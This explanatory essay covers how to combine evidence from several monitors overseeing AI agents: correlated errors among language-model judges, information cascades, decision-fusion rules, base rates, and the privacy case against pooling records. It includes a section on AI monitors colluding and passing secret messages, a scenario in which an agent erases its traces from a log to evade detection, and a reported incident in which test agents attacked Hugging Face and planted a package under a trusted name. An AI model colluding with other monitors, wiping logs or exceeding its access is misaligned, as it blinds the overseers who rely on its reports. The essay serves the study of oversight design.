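The table treats false alarms as independent in both cases. The blind spot most harms the any-flag rule, which depends on one monitor noticing what the others missed. The two stricter rules do better than before, because the monitors agree more often and each catch 75% of the violations outside the blind spot. But no rule can catch more than 80% of all violations, no matter how many monitors with the same blind spot are added.

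Under the any-flag rule with independent errors, the second monitor raises the share of violations caught from 60% to 84%, and the third raises it to 93.6%. If the monitors share the blind spot, the second raises it only to 75% and the third to 78.8%. The third then adds less than four percentage points of detection while raising the false-alarm rate by about eight. A fourth monitor with the same blind spot would add less than one point of detection. A fourth whose misses were unrelated to the others' would add almost 13 points, or about six if it caught only 30% of violations, so it is worth accepting a weaker monitor to get one that doesn't share the blind spot.

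### The effective number of monitors

The correlation *r* between two monitors' errors is a common measure of shared error. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same cases. In the example, two given monitors both miss a violation with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25² = 0.25. If they erred independently, this probability would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Dividing the difference, 0.09, by the variance of one monitor's errors, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, gives *r* = 0.375.

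The effective number of monitors is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the actual number. Here it is 3/1.75, or about 1.7. It measures how much the share of monitors that miss a violation varies from one violation to the next. With many independent monitors, this share stays close to 40%, but correlated errors make it vary more. The three monitors' share varies as much as it would with 1.7 independent monitors. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so no panel with this correlation can have an effective number above about 2.7.

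Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that this number does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote or mean that this many judges could replace the full panel. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that for three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail together.

If each of the three monitors misses 40% of violations and each pair has a correlation of 0.375, the chance that all three miss a violation can be anything from 10% to 25%. At 10%, the any-flag rule catches 90% of violations but the two-flag rule catches only 45%. At 25%, both rules catch 75%. Two designers with the same correlation figures could therefore need different rules. Testing the monitors on known violations and counting how often all three miss is safer than relying on pairwise correlations.

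Chen counted shared failures among 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. With only 17 such problems the true rate is uncertain (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), but the underestimate is worrying for anyone who relies on pairwise figures. In a constructed test by Hossain and colleagues, the effective number computed from judges' votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0 while their majority decisions became less reliable, because the errors were concentrated in a subgroup of the judges.

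### Why judge before talking?

Keeping monitors apart until each has judged prevents copying, which is one source of correlation between their judgments. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 that copying can mislead a group even when everyone in it reasons well. They called the result an information cascade, which arises when people decide in turn and can see the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them.

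Suppose a case is equally likely to be a violation or innocent, and each monitor's own evidence points the right way 60% of the time. The first monitor follows its evidence. If the second reaches the same verdict, the third should agree with them even if its own evidence points the other way, because two verdicts outweigh one piece of evidence. The fourth can learn nothing from the third's verdict, so it is in the same position, as is every later monitor. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the process starts again with the third.

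Two opening verdicts are both right with probability 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.16. The cascade therefore ends up wrong with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), about 31%, and further monitors do nothing to reduce this. If 101 monitors with the same quality of evidence voted without seeing one another's verdicts, their majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. (The calculation assumes that a monitor who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes by its own.)

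In an experiment published in 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Swiss geography and crime, five times for each question, and let some of them see other participants' estimates between rounds. Seeing others' estimates made the students more confident and brought their answers closer together, but it did not make the group as a whole more accurate. An outsider who saw only the final answers would have taken the agreement for stronger evidence than it was.

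Later work disputed how far this generalises. Simon Farrell replied in the same year that the individual participants had become more accurate, even if the crowd had not. In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported that exchanging estimates improved the group's average when nobody was central in the network, but that a central person could pull the group towards their own error. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked members of a crowd of more than 5,000 to answer questions alone and then discuss some of them in groups of five. Averaging the answers agreed by a few groups gave a more accurate result than averaging the whole crowd's first answers.

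These findings are compatible because discussion can help when people bring reasons that others lack, but does harm when they defer to a number or a prominent person. For monitors, the findings support Lu's order of judging first and comparing afterwards.

Keeping the monitors from communicating does not remove the causes they share. Votes can be statistically dependent even when they do not influence one another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to think otherwise. Voters who never meet may still have heard the same lying witness, learned the same method or sat in the same noisy room. One can restore statistical independence by considering only cases in which the common causes are the same, but in some of those cases nearly everyone will be wrong. The blind spot in the example is such a case. When an agent is missing from the developer's list, all the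 monitors miss it every time, even though they do not influence one another.

### Programs written apart

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate programmers write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

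Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other and answered their questions by email to avoid accidentally giving hints. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

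Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared faults came from natural misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers near the limit of the computer's precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees. The common faults that the researchers first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so having programmers work at separate universities had not prevented them.

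Knight and Leveson offer two explanations that are relevant to monitors. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the second explanation is right, training and certifying monitors could make each of them better while making their remaining errors more alike.

The experiment used one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, although the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other versions. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson accepted that several versions may still be more reliable than one, and claimed only that engineers should not calculate the gain as if failures were independent.

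### Language models that make the same mistakes

Monitors increasingly use language models to read more records than any human team could, so it matters whether different models fail on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models in three datasets. The first contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the second contains 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and the third contains 20 models' ratings of 1,800 résumé-job pairs.

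In the first dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. In the second, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

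*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes.

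They also had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. (A later section covers the extreme case, a model judging its own work.) This could make an AI monitor lenient towards the errors it would make itself. The researchers caution that they established correlation, not causation, and measured similarity only on multiple-choice tasks.

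By 2026 several groups had calculated effective numbers for panels of AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shops. Hossain and colleagues had models choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs for which the right choice was known. Their models included open-weight ones, which anyone can download, and the leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

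| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 commercial and 5 open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

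Unanimous verdicts are especially easy to overtrust. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% expected if the judges had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated, and more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

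Using models from different companies may not help much. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was usefully lower across model families (0.34) than within one (0.53). But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three versions of Google's Gemini were with each other (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07, which suggests that mixing levels of capability can matter more than mixing companies.

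However, more independence does not guarantee a better vote. A majority vote of the three leading models was 93.3% accurate, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of 11, whose weaker members could outvote the stronger ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Voting loses many of those correct answers because the count does not show which dissenter is right. An overseer who can investigate may do better by checking the records when even one monitor raises a flag, if the false alarms are few enough to handle.

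People seem to be more independent than models, though not fully independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, assuming for simplicity that the annotators are interchangeable.

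All these studies of models gave every judge on a panel the same material, so they describe duplicated oversight. Monitors that see different evidence should share fewer causes of error, since a misleading transcript cannot mislead someone who reads only network logs. How much this lowers the correlation between their errors is unknown and will differ by type of violation. Some of the advantage would disappear if the evaluator, the cloud provider and the privacy authority all used the same company's model to read their records.

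### Would capable AI monitors collude?

The errors discussed so far coincide by accident, but AI monitors might also stay silent together on purpose. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems capable enough to matter probably would. It compares having AIs oversee each other to a few children governing a city of sociopaths by rewarding informers from a chest of treasure, which works only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

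The argument is that monitors whose goals conflict with ours would lose every later chance to pursue those goals if they helped humans build a reliably aligned superintelligence. No reward for reporting could make up for that loss, so they would be most tempted to collude when oversight matters most. The page adds that models trained separately can already send each other secret messages.

If this is right, the correlations measured in tests give no reassurance, because colluding monitors could perform well on ordinary cases and fail together only on the ones they chose. A panel of AI monitors with a high effective number on known violations might then provide no protection against a serious one.

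One reply is to use monitors too simple to plan anything, such as a program that counts the network connections each agent opens. The page partly covers this with the question of whether the monitors would be clever enough to recognise the tricks of the systems they watch. A simple monitor can still catch conduct that leaves a physical trace, such as a large transfer of data, but it is less likely to notice a subtle falsehood in a research report.

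Under the any-flag rule, one honest monitor is enough to trigger an investigation, so collusion succeeds only if every monitor takes part. How much protection this gives depends on whether the monitors' honesty is independent. If each of three monitors has a 40% chance of being willing to collude, the chance that all three are willing is 6.4% if their dispositions are independent, but 40% if they are copies of one model. Preventing the monitors from communicating also helps less when they are copies, because each can guess what the others will do.

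*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) would require a developer that relies on AI monitors to explain why they would not collude, though it does not claim to have ruled collusion out. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer first shows that no part of the system is likely to cause one alone, and then separately that the parts are unlikely to cause one by interacting. Good results from testing each monitor alone would therefore not be enough.

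The objection is strongest against a panel made up only of capable models, especially copies of the same one. It is weaker if people also read the raw records and their flags alone can start an investigation, because colluding systems would then have to deceive those people too.

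## What can be seen only when the evidence is put together?

When violations are rare, most flags are false alarms, even from a reasonably good monitor. Suppose 1% of 10,000 cases are violations, which makes 100 violations and 9,900 innocent cases. With the error rates assumed earlier, each of the three monitors flags 60 violations and 990 innocent cases. Only 60 of its 1,050 flags, or 5.7%, are therefore correct. A case flagged by several monitors can be much more likely to be a violation, and some violations don't show up in any single monitor's records.

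### Adding up weak flags

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a violation after each new piece of evidence. It is easiest to apply to odds, the ratio of violations to innocent cases. Here the odds start at 1 to 99. A flag is six times as likely in a violation (60%) as in an innocent case (10%), so each flag multiplies the odds by six.

| Flags on the same case | Violations, out of 10,000 cases | Innocent cases | Odds | Probability of a violation |
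|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 990 | 6 to 99 | 5.7% |
| Two | 36 | 99 | 36 to 99 | 26.7% |
| Three | 21.6 | 9.9 | 216 to 99 | 68.6% |

Suppose the rule is to suspend an agent once a violation is more likely than not. No monitor should suspend an agent on its own flag, since each sees a probability of only 5.7%. If all three have flagged the same agent and nobody compares the flags, the agent keeps running, although the combined probability is 68.6%. Every monitor has applied the rule correctly. (Fear of missing such combinations led American agencies to share more intelligence after the attacks of 11 September 2001.)

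A 50% threshold for suspension makes sense when a needless suspension does as much harm as leaving a violation alone. If a needless inquiry does only a twentieth as much harm, the threshold for opening an inquiry falls to 1/21, or about 4.8%, and a single flag is enough to open one.

When a monitor checks a case and doesn't flag it, that is also evidence, and it multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. After two flags, the probability is 26.7% if the third monitor hasn't checked the case yet, but only 13.9% if it has checked and found nothing. An office that receives flags without a list of the cases each monitor has checked can't tell which probability applies.

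Multiplying by six for each flag assumes that the flags are independent of one another, both among violations and among innocent cases. The result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose that one innocent case in 100, such as a nightly backup that looks like theft in every log, misleads all three monitors, while each monitor's overall false-alarm rate stays at 10%. The share of innocent cases that all three flag then rises from 0.1% to about 1.07%, and the probability of a violation after three flags falls from 68.6% to 16.9%.

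### Records that mean nothing apart

In the example so far, each monitor's own records make a violation more or less likely, but sometimes only the combined records do. Suppose an agent handles customers' files, deletes half of them as instructed, and must report truthfully what it did with each. The outside evaluator reads the report in the transcript, and the cloud provider can see in its storage log whether the file is gone. A violation here is a false report, so it occurs exactly when the two records don't match.

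| Agent's report | Storage log | Cases out of 10,000 | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | File gone | 4,950 | No |
| Deleted | File still there | 50 | Yes |
| Kept | File gone | 50 | Yes |
| Kept | File still there | 4,950 | No |

The agent reports a deletion in 5,000 cases, of which 50, or 1%, are violations. The share is also 1% when the agent reports keeping the file, and it is 1% for either entry in the provider's log. Each record alone leaves the probability of a violation unchanged, but the two together show whether a violation occurred. Information theorists call this synergy. The standard example in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) is exclusive or (XOR), a function of two random bits that equals 1 exactly when they differ. Either bit alone gives no information about the result.

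If the evaluator and the provider exchange only their verdicts, they cannot recover what their combined records would show. The evaluator bases its verdict on how likely a violation looks from the transcript. That probability is 1% in every case, so it reaches the same verdict all 10,000 times, as does the provider. An office that collects both sets of verdicts learns nothing from them, because it could have predicted every one. Exchanging exact probabilities over many rounds doesn't help either, because each side already knows that the other will announce 1%.

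Two people can exchange opinions until they agree and still have a poor estimate, although the theory of such exchanges is otherwise encouraging. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two honest, rational people start from the same beliefs, and their current opinions are common knowledge between them, those opinions must be equal. *The Complexity of Agreement*, by Aaronson, showed that two such people can come close to agreement after a fairly short exchange, whose length depends on how close they want to get and not on how much they know. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) uses the XOR case to show that their agreed estimate can be poor. Each side sees one of two random bits and estimates the probability that their XOR is 1. Both say one half from the start, so they already agree, but their combined records would show whether the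 answer is 0 or 1.

Frongillo and colleagues also identify when agreement is enough. Two records are substitutes if seeing one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. An exact copy is the extreme substitute because it adds nothing for someone who has the original. The two bits in the XOR case are complements, since learning one does not reduce the expected squared error of someone who knows neither, but removes an error of 1/4 for someone who already knows the other. The paper proves that if the records are substitutes, and remain so whatever the two people have already told each other, then two people who nearly agree are nearly as accurate as if they had shared everything. Without such a condition, agreement can have little value. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies people who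 tell each other which action they expect to be best, and shows that the benefit of agreeing falls exponentially as the problem requires more communication.

In the deletion example, the provider could settle every case by sending the evaluator a single bit, as long as the bit indicates whether the file is gone rather than whether the provider suspects anything. Monitors can therefore sometimes share far less than their full records if they choose the right information to send.

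Many violations fall between these extremes. Suppose that 10% of files leave the company and, independently, 10% contain personal data. Files that do both are violations, and they make up 1% of the total. A monitor that sees only that one condition is met puts the probability of a violation at 10%. If monitors raise flags only at 50%, neither does so, and exchanging flags doesn't reveal the violation. Exchanging probabilities does. If the privacy authority reports 10%, the provider can infer that the file contains personal data, because the authority would otherwise have reported 0%. The provider's own log shows whether the file left the company, so the provider can then tell whether there was a violation.

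OpenAI and Hugging Face had to combine evidence like this in July 2026. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know who was responsible. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about strange activity linked to a test of its models' hacking ability. OpenAI already knew about the attack on Hugging Face and had contacted the company about it as a customer, but according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, nothing at the time indicated that the two incidents were connected.

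On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that its agents had used, and it contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The few matching strings showed that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. Two alerts without details would not have contained these strings. The case was not pure synergy, though, because another company's credentials are suspicious on their own.

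### Sensors that decide apart

The engineering theory of decentralised detection covers detectors that must each decide before anyone combines the results. It began with a 1981 paper by Robert Tenney and Nils Sandell about sensors that cannot see one another's readings. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) works through their two-sensor problem. If the readings are independent given the truth, each sensor should flag when its evidence exceeds a threshold. But the best threshold for one sensor depends on the other's decision rule, even though the sensors never communicate.

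A monitor that doesn't know how its flags will be used will probably set its threshold wrong. If any flag triggers an inquiry, the provider's flag changes the outcome only when the evaluator hasn't flagged the case. That happens in 90% of innocent cases and 40% of violations, so the provider should require evidence 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as strong as it would need alone. If an inquiry requires flags from both, the provider's flag matters only when the evaluator has also flagged the case. That happens in 60% of violations and 10% of innocent cases, so the provider can flag on evidence a sixth as strong as it would need alone.

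Zeynel Chair and Pramod Varshney took up the other half of the problem in 1986: how to combine the decisions once the sensors have made them. If monitor *i* catches a share *dᵢ* of violations and flags a share *fᵢ* of innocent cases, their rule adds up

ln(*dᵢ*/*fᵢ*) for every monitor that flags the case, and ln((1 − *dᵢ*)/(1 − *fᵢ*)) for every monitor that does not.

The office acts if the sum exceeds a threshold. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, which turns multiplying odds into adding weights. In the example, a flag adds 1.79, a silence subtracts 0.81, and the threshold for a 50% probability is ln 99, or 4.60. Three flags total 5.38, which exceeds the threshold, but two flags and one silence total only 2.77.

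The weights matter more when the monitors have different error rates. Suppose one monitor catches 50% of violations and falsely flags 1% of innocent cases, while a second catches 90% and falsely flags 45%. A flag from the first multiplies the odds of a violation by 50, which raises a 1% probability to 33.6%. A flag from the second only doubles the odds, which raises the probability to 2.0%, but the absence of a flag from it is useful evidence of innocence because it misses few violations. A majority vote would give both monitors the same weight. According to *Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Social Learning and Symmetric Fusion* (2014), people rarely weight votes unequally, except by giving someone a veto or the final decision.

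Overseers of AI mostly lack the numbers needed to calculate the weights. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) lists these as each sensor's performance, the prior probability of the event and the costs of the possible decisions. The rule also assumes that the decisions are independent given the truth, which is completely false in the deletion example. If each monitor flagged every file that its record shows as deleted, its flags would be equally common among violations and innocent cases, so each flag would get a weight of ln 1 = 0, even though the two monitors' flags together would fully distinguish violations from innocent cases. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, report that when observations depend on one another, simple thresholds are no longer optimal for the individual sensors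 and the best solution is in general intractable.

### What one bit leaves out

A flag doesn't show how strong the evidence was. Suppose each monitor finds strong evidence in 30% of violations and 1% of innocent cases, and weak evidence in another 30% of violations and another 9% of innocent cases. It still flags 60% of violations and 10% of innocent cases overall, but strong evidence multiplies the odds of a violation by 30 and weak evidence by only 3.3.

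| What the office receives from two monitors | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Two flags, strength unknown | 26.7% |
| Two strong flags | 90.1% |
| One strong, one weak | 50.3% |
| Two weak flags | 10.1% |

When three monitors report only whether they flag a case, and the threshold is 50%, the office acts only if all three flag it. It catches 21.6% of violations and acts against 0.1% of innocent cases. If each monitor also reports whether its flag is strong or weak, which takes one extra bit, the office can act on two strong flags, or on one strong and two weak ones, and can ignore three weak ones. It then catches 29.7% of violations and acts against 0.05% of innocent cases.

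*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in sensor networks. Yes-or-no reports save bandwidth but discard information, and the Chair–Varshney rule is optimal only for the information that remains. Even so, *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* describes some problems with limited communication in which many sensors sending one bit each outperform fewer sensors sending more detail. That result carries over poorly to AI oversight, where independent monitors are scarce and sending a second bit takes almost no extra bandwidth. A flag also omits the details needed to match it with other evidence, such as the credentials in the Hugging Face case, and grading the flag's strength would not supply them.

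### A thousand false alarms for ten violations

Rare violations remain hard to find even when the evidence is combined. Suppose that an office pools all three streams on 100,000 agent runs, ten of which are violations. Its test catches all ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the innocent runs. That produces about 1,000 false alarms, so the probability that a flagged run is a violation is about 1%, the same probability that the three monitors started with before any of them had raised a flag. For half of the flagged runs to be violations, the test would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000.

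Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, for this reason, false alarms limit systems that look for break-ins on computer networks more than missed attacks do. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (2012) give the example of a hypothetical network with a million audit records a day and one or two intrusions that leave ten records each. With two intrusions, a detector that caught all 20 records and wrongly flagged one innocent record in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day.

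Pooling can make the problem worse, because the office may then search everyone's records instead of only the few cases that already looked suspicious. Comparing each of 1,000 outgoing files with each of 1,000 copies of personal data takes a million comparisons. If one pair in 1,000 matches by chance in size and timing, the office gets 1,000 false matches. The system would be pointless if the office ignored the alarms, but acting on all of them would be ruinous. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* tries to ease this dilemma with rules about how long to wait before responding.

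### Repeated and corrupted evidence

Pooled evidence also misleads when the same fact is counted more than once. Suppose the evaluator mentions a suspicion to the provider and the privacy authority, and both flag the agent because of it. The office counts three flags, calculates a 68.6% probability that the agent is guilty, and suspends it. But the provider's and privacy authority's flags add no new evidence, so the probability is only 5.7%. About 94 of every 100 agents the office suspends this way are innocent, when it expected about 31. Sending a note of where each flag came from along with the flag would prevent this mistake.

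A corrupted stream can do more damage, especially if everyone trusts it. Suppose the provider's logs now let it catch 99% of violations, with false alarms on 1% of innocent cases. A flag from the provider then multiplies the odds of a violation by 99, and the absence of a flag divides them by 99. If all three monitors flag a real violation, the combined probability is 97.3%. If the agent has erased its traces from the provider's log, the provider doesn't flag the violation and the probability falls to 0.4%, lower than before any monitor checked. The agent has cancelled two correct flags by controlling one stream. If any single flag could start an inquiry, erasing the log would not have prevented it.

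OpenAI's agents have already corrupted a store of trusted material. According to OpenAI's report, in July they made an internal software repository save, under a trusted package's name, a package that they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran it.

Placing less confidence in the trusted stream limits the damage. Viswanathan and Varshney describe methods for doing this with a sensor that may be jammed or defective. If the office allows a 5% chance that a violator has wiped the provider's log, two flags from the other monitors and none from the provider imply a 2.1% probability of a violation, instead of 0.4%. The discount makes almost no difference when the log is sound, since three flags still imply a probability of 97.2%.

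### Losing the second opinion

A central office that combines everything generally detects the most, according to Abdelkader and colleagues, but it is also a single point of failure. Suppose the pooled judgement catches 90% of the violations that a single stream could have revealed. The other 10% go undetected because there is no other monitor to catch them. Under the any-flag rule, the three separate monitors miss 6.4% if their errors are independent, though with many more needless inquiries. Pooling may therefore detect fewer of the violations that a single stream can reveal, but separate monitors detect none of the false deletion reports.

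A forged log entry in the pooled file will mislead a second reviewer as well as the first, so adding a reviewer does not restore the protection that separation provided. If the monitors record their verdicts before they pool their evidence, as Lu recommends, a later reviewer can at least see whether one of them dissented and why.

An overseer can also keep one stream out of the pool and use it to check the alarms, provided the pooled test works without it. In the example with 100,000 runs, a reserved monitor with the usual error rates would confirm six of the ten true alarms and 100 of the 1,000 false ones. Investigators would then examine 106 cases instead of 1,010, but would miss four real violations.

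## Why keep the evidence apart?

Combining records can reveal private facts about a person as easily as it can reveal a violation. Suppose a clinic's door log lists each visitor's name and arrival time but not the reason for the visit, and the pharmacy next door records each drug it sells and the time of sale but not the buyer's name. Someone with both logs can often work out who is ill and with what, although neither log contains that information.

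Civil libertarians build an argument against pooling on this:

1. Combined records reveal things about a person that no single record does.
2. Whoever holds the combined records gains power over that person.
3. Rules on how the holder may use the records protect people less well than having no combined file.

If all three claims hold, authorities should keep their records apart even when each authority obtained its records lawfully. The claim about rules is the most doubtful, because keeping records apart is itself a rule that somebody can change.

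### What combined records reveal

In 1983 West Germany planned a census with compulsory questions on topics including religion, rent, occupation and the journey to work. Towns could use the answers to correct their registers of residents, and statistical offices could pass individual answers, without names, to other authorities. The Federal Constitutional Court (1983) upheld the questions, subject to extra safeguards, but struck down these transfers. It reasoned that computers can link records from many sources into an almost complete profile of a person, so people can no longer assume that any piece of data is insignificant.

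The court derived from this a right to "informational self-determination", under which people decide in principle who may learn and use their personal data. The state can restrict the right only through a clear statute that serves an overriding public interest. The statute must also state what the data is for, and an authority that wants to use it for something else needs new legal grounds. This rule is called purpose limitation. The court relaxed it for statistics because nobody can list every later use of a census. Instead, it required officials to make the answers anonymous as early as possible.

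Removing names from a dataset does little to make it anonymous. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in a hospital dataset that contained no names. She matched date of birth, sex and ZIP code against a voter list she had bought for $20. She later estimated that these three facts uniquely identify 87% of Americans, though Philippe Golle put the figure at 63% in 2006.

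American courts came to a similar idea through police surveillance. Police in Washington used GPS to track Antoine Jones's car on public roads for four weeks. The Supreme Court had already held that following a car on a single such trip is not a search under the Fourth Amendment, which usually requires a warrant for searches. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the four weeks of tracking, taken as a whole, was a search. A stranger might see one trip, but practically nobody would see them all, and together they reveal habits, illnesses and friendships. Lawyers call this the mosaic argument, after the way small tiles combine to form a picture.

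The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), but the majority relied on the physical act of attaching the tracker to the car. Five justices, in separate opinions, were sympathetic to the argument from duration. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain seven days or more of a phone's location records from the phone company. The majority did not formally adopt the mosaic argument, but its concern about a detailed chronicle of someone's movements comes close to it.

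Orin Kerr, a law professor, had urged courts in 2012 to reject the argument. Courts traditionally examine each act of surveillance separately and ask whether it was a search. Under the mosaic approach, acts that are lawful individually can be unlawful together, and Kerr thought courts would struggle to say when. They would have to decide how many days of surveillance are too many, whether records from different agencies or different technologies count together, and whether the first day becomes unlawful because of the twenty-eighth. Police officers need to know the answers beforehand. Kerr preferred to let legislatures set the limits.

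His objection is a good one against a rule that counts days, but it is weaker against a rule about merging files, because an official can identify a merger in advance. German law takes this approach. The Federal Constitutional Court treats linking data from different sources as an interference with rights in itself, even if each authority collected its own data lawfully, so it does not have to decide when separate pieces of data add up to a picture of someone.

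### Power over people

Information gives power mainly to those who can act on it. A statistical office that knows everyone's rent can do little to a tenant, but a police force can search their flat. The German court relied on this difference when it ruled on a counter-terrorism database linking the country's police and intelligence services.

German intelligence services may collect information widely and secretly, before any danger arises, but may not arrest anyone. The police can use force, but they generally need a concrete suspicion or danger first, and they must mostly work in the open. If the two shared their files freely, the police could act on information they would not have been allowed to collect themselves. The Federal Constitutional Court (2013) therefore ruled that the two may share data only in exceptional cases. "The legal order does not allow for a secret police," it wrote.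 The court saw the barriers between authorities as a constitutional requirement, not a flaw in how the state is organised.

German lawyers call the division of information among public offices the informational separation of powers. A constitution divides authority so that no office can do everything, and the same reasoning supports dividing what offices know. An authority may still pass on data for a new purpose. But if the data came from an intrusive method such as a wiretap, Germany's constitutional court requires that the new purpose could also have justified using that method.

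The court accepted the database in principle because it worked mainly as an index. An officer who searched for a suspect saw basic details, such as an address and a photograph, and learned which authority had entered them. To read the sensitive fields, such as bank details or religion, the officer had to ask that authority, which applied its own law in deciding whether to share them. The officer could open them directly only in an emergency.

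The court rejected some of the details. Officers could search the hidden fields, for instance for everyone of a given religion who had visited a given meeting place. The search returned the names of the people who matched, which revealed what the hidden fields contained. Until parliament changed the law, the court allowed such a search to show only where to ask for more information. It also objected to the listing of "contact persons", who might know nothing about terrorism. Under the Federal Constitutional Court's *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* (2020), authorities may mine such a database for new connections only to protect particularly weighty interests.

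People may also change their behaviour because a file exists, even if nobody uses it. In 1983 the court worried that citizens who expect the authorities to record their presence at a demonstration might stay at home. Jon Penney found some evidence of this sort of effect in 2016. Visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped abruptly after the June 2013 revelations about American surveillance. His study could not show why individual readers stayed away, but the timing fits the court's worry.

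### Would rules on use be enough?

American law relies more on rules about use. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, a federal agency may not disclose a person's record to anyone, including another agency, without that person's written consent. The act has a dozen exceptions. The broadest allows disclosure for any "routine use" that the agency has announced publicly and that is compatible with the reason for collecting the record, and agencies have often interpreted this generously. The act also covers only citizens and permanent residents.

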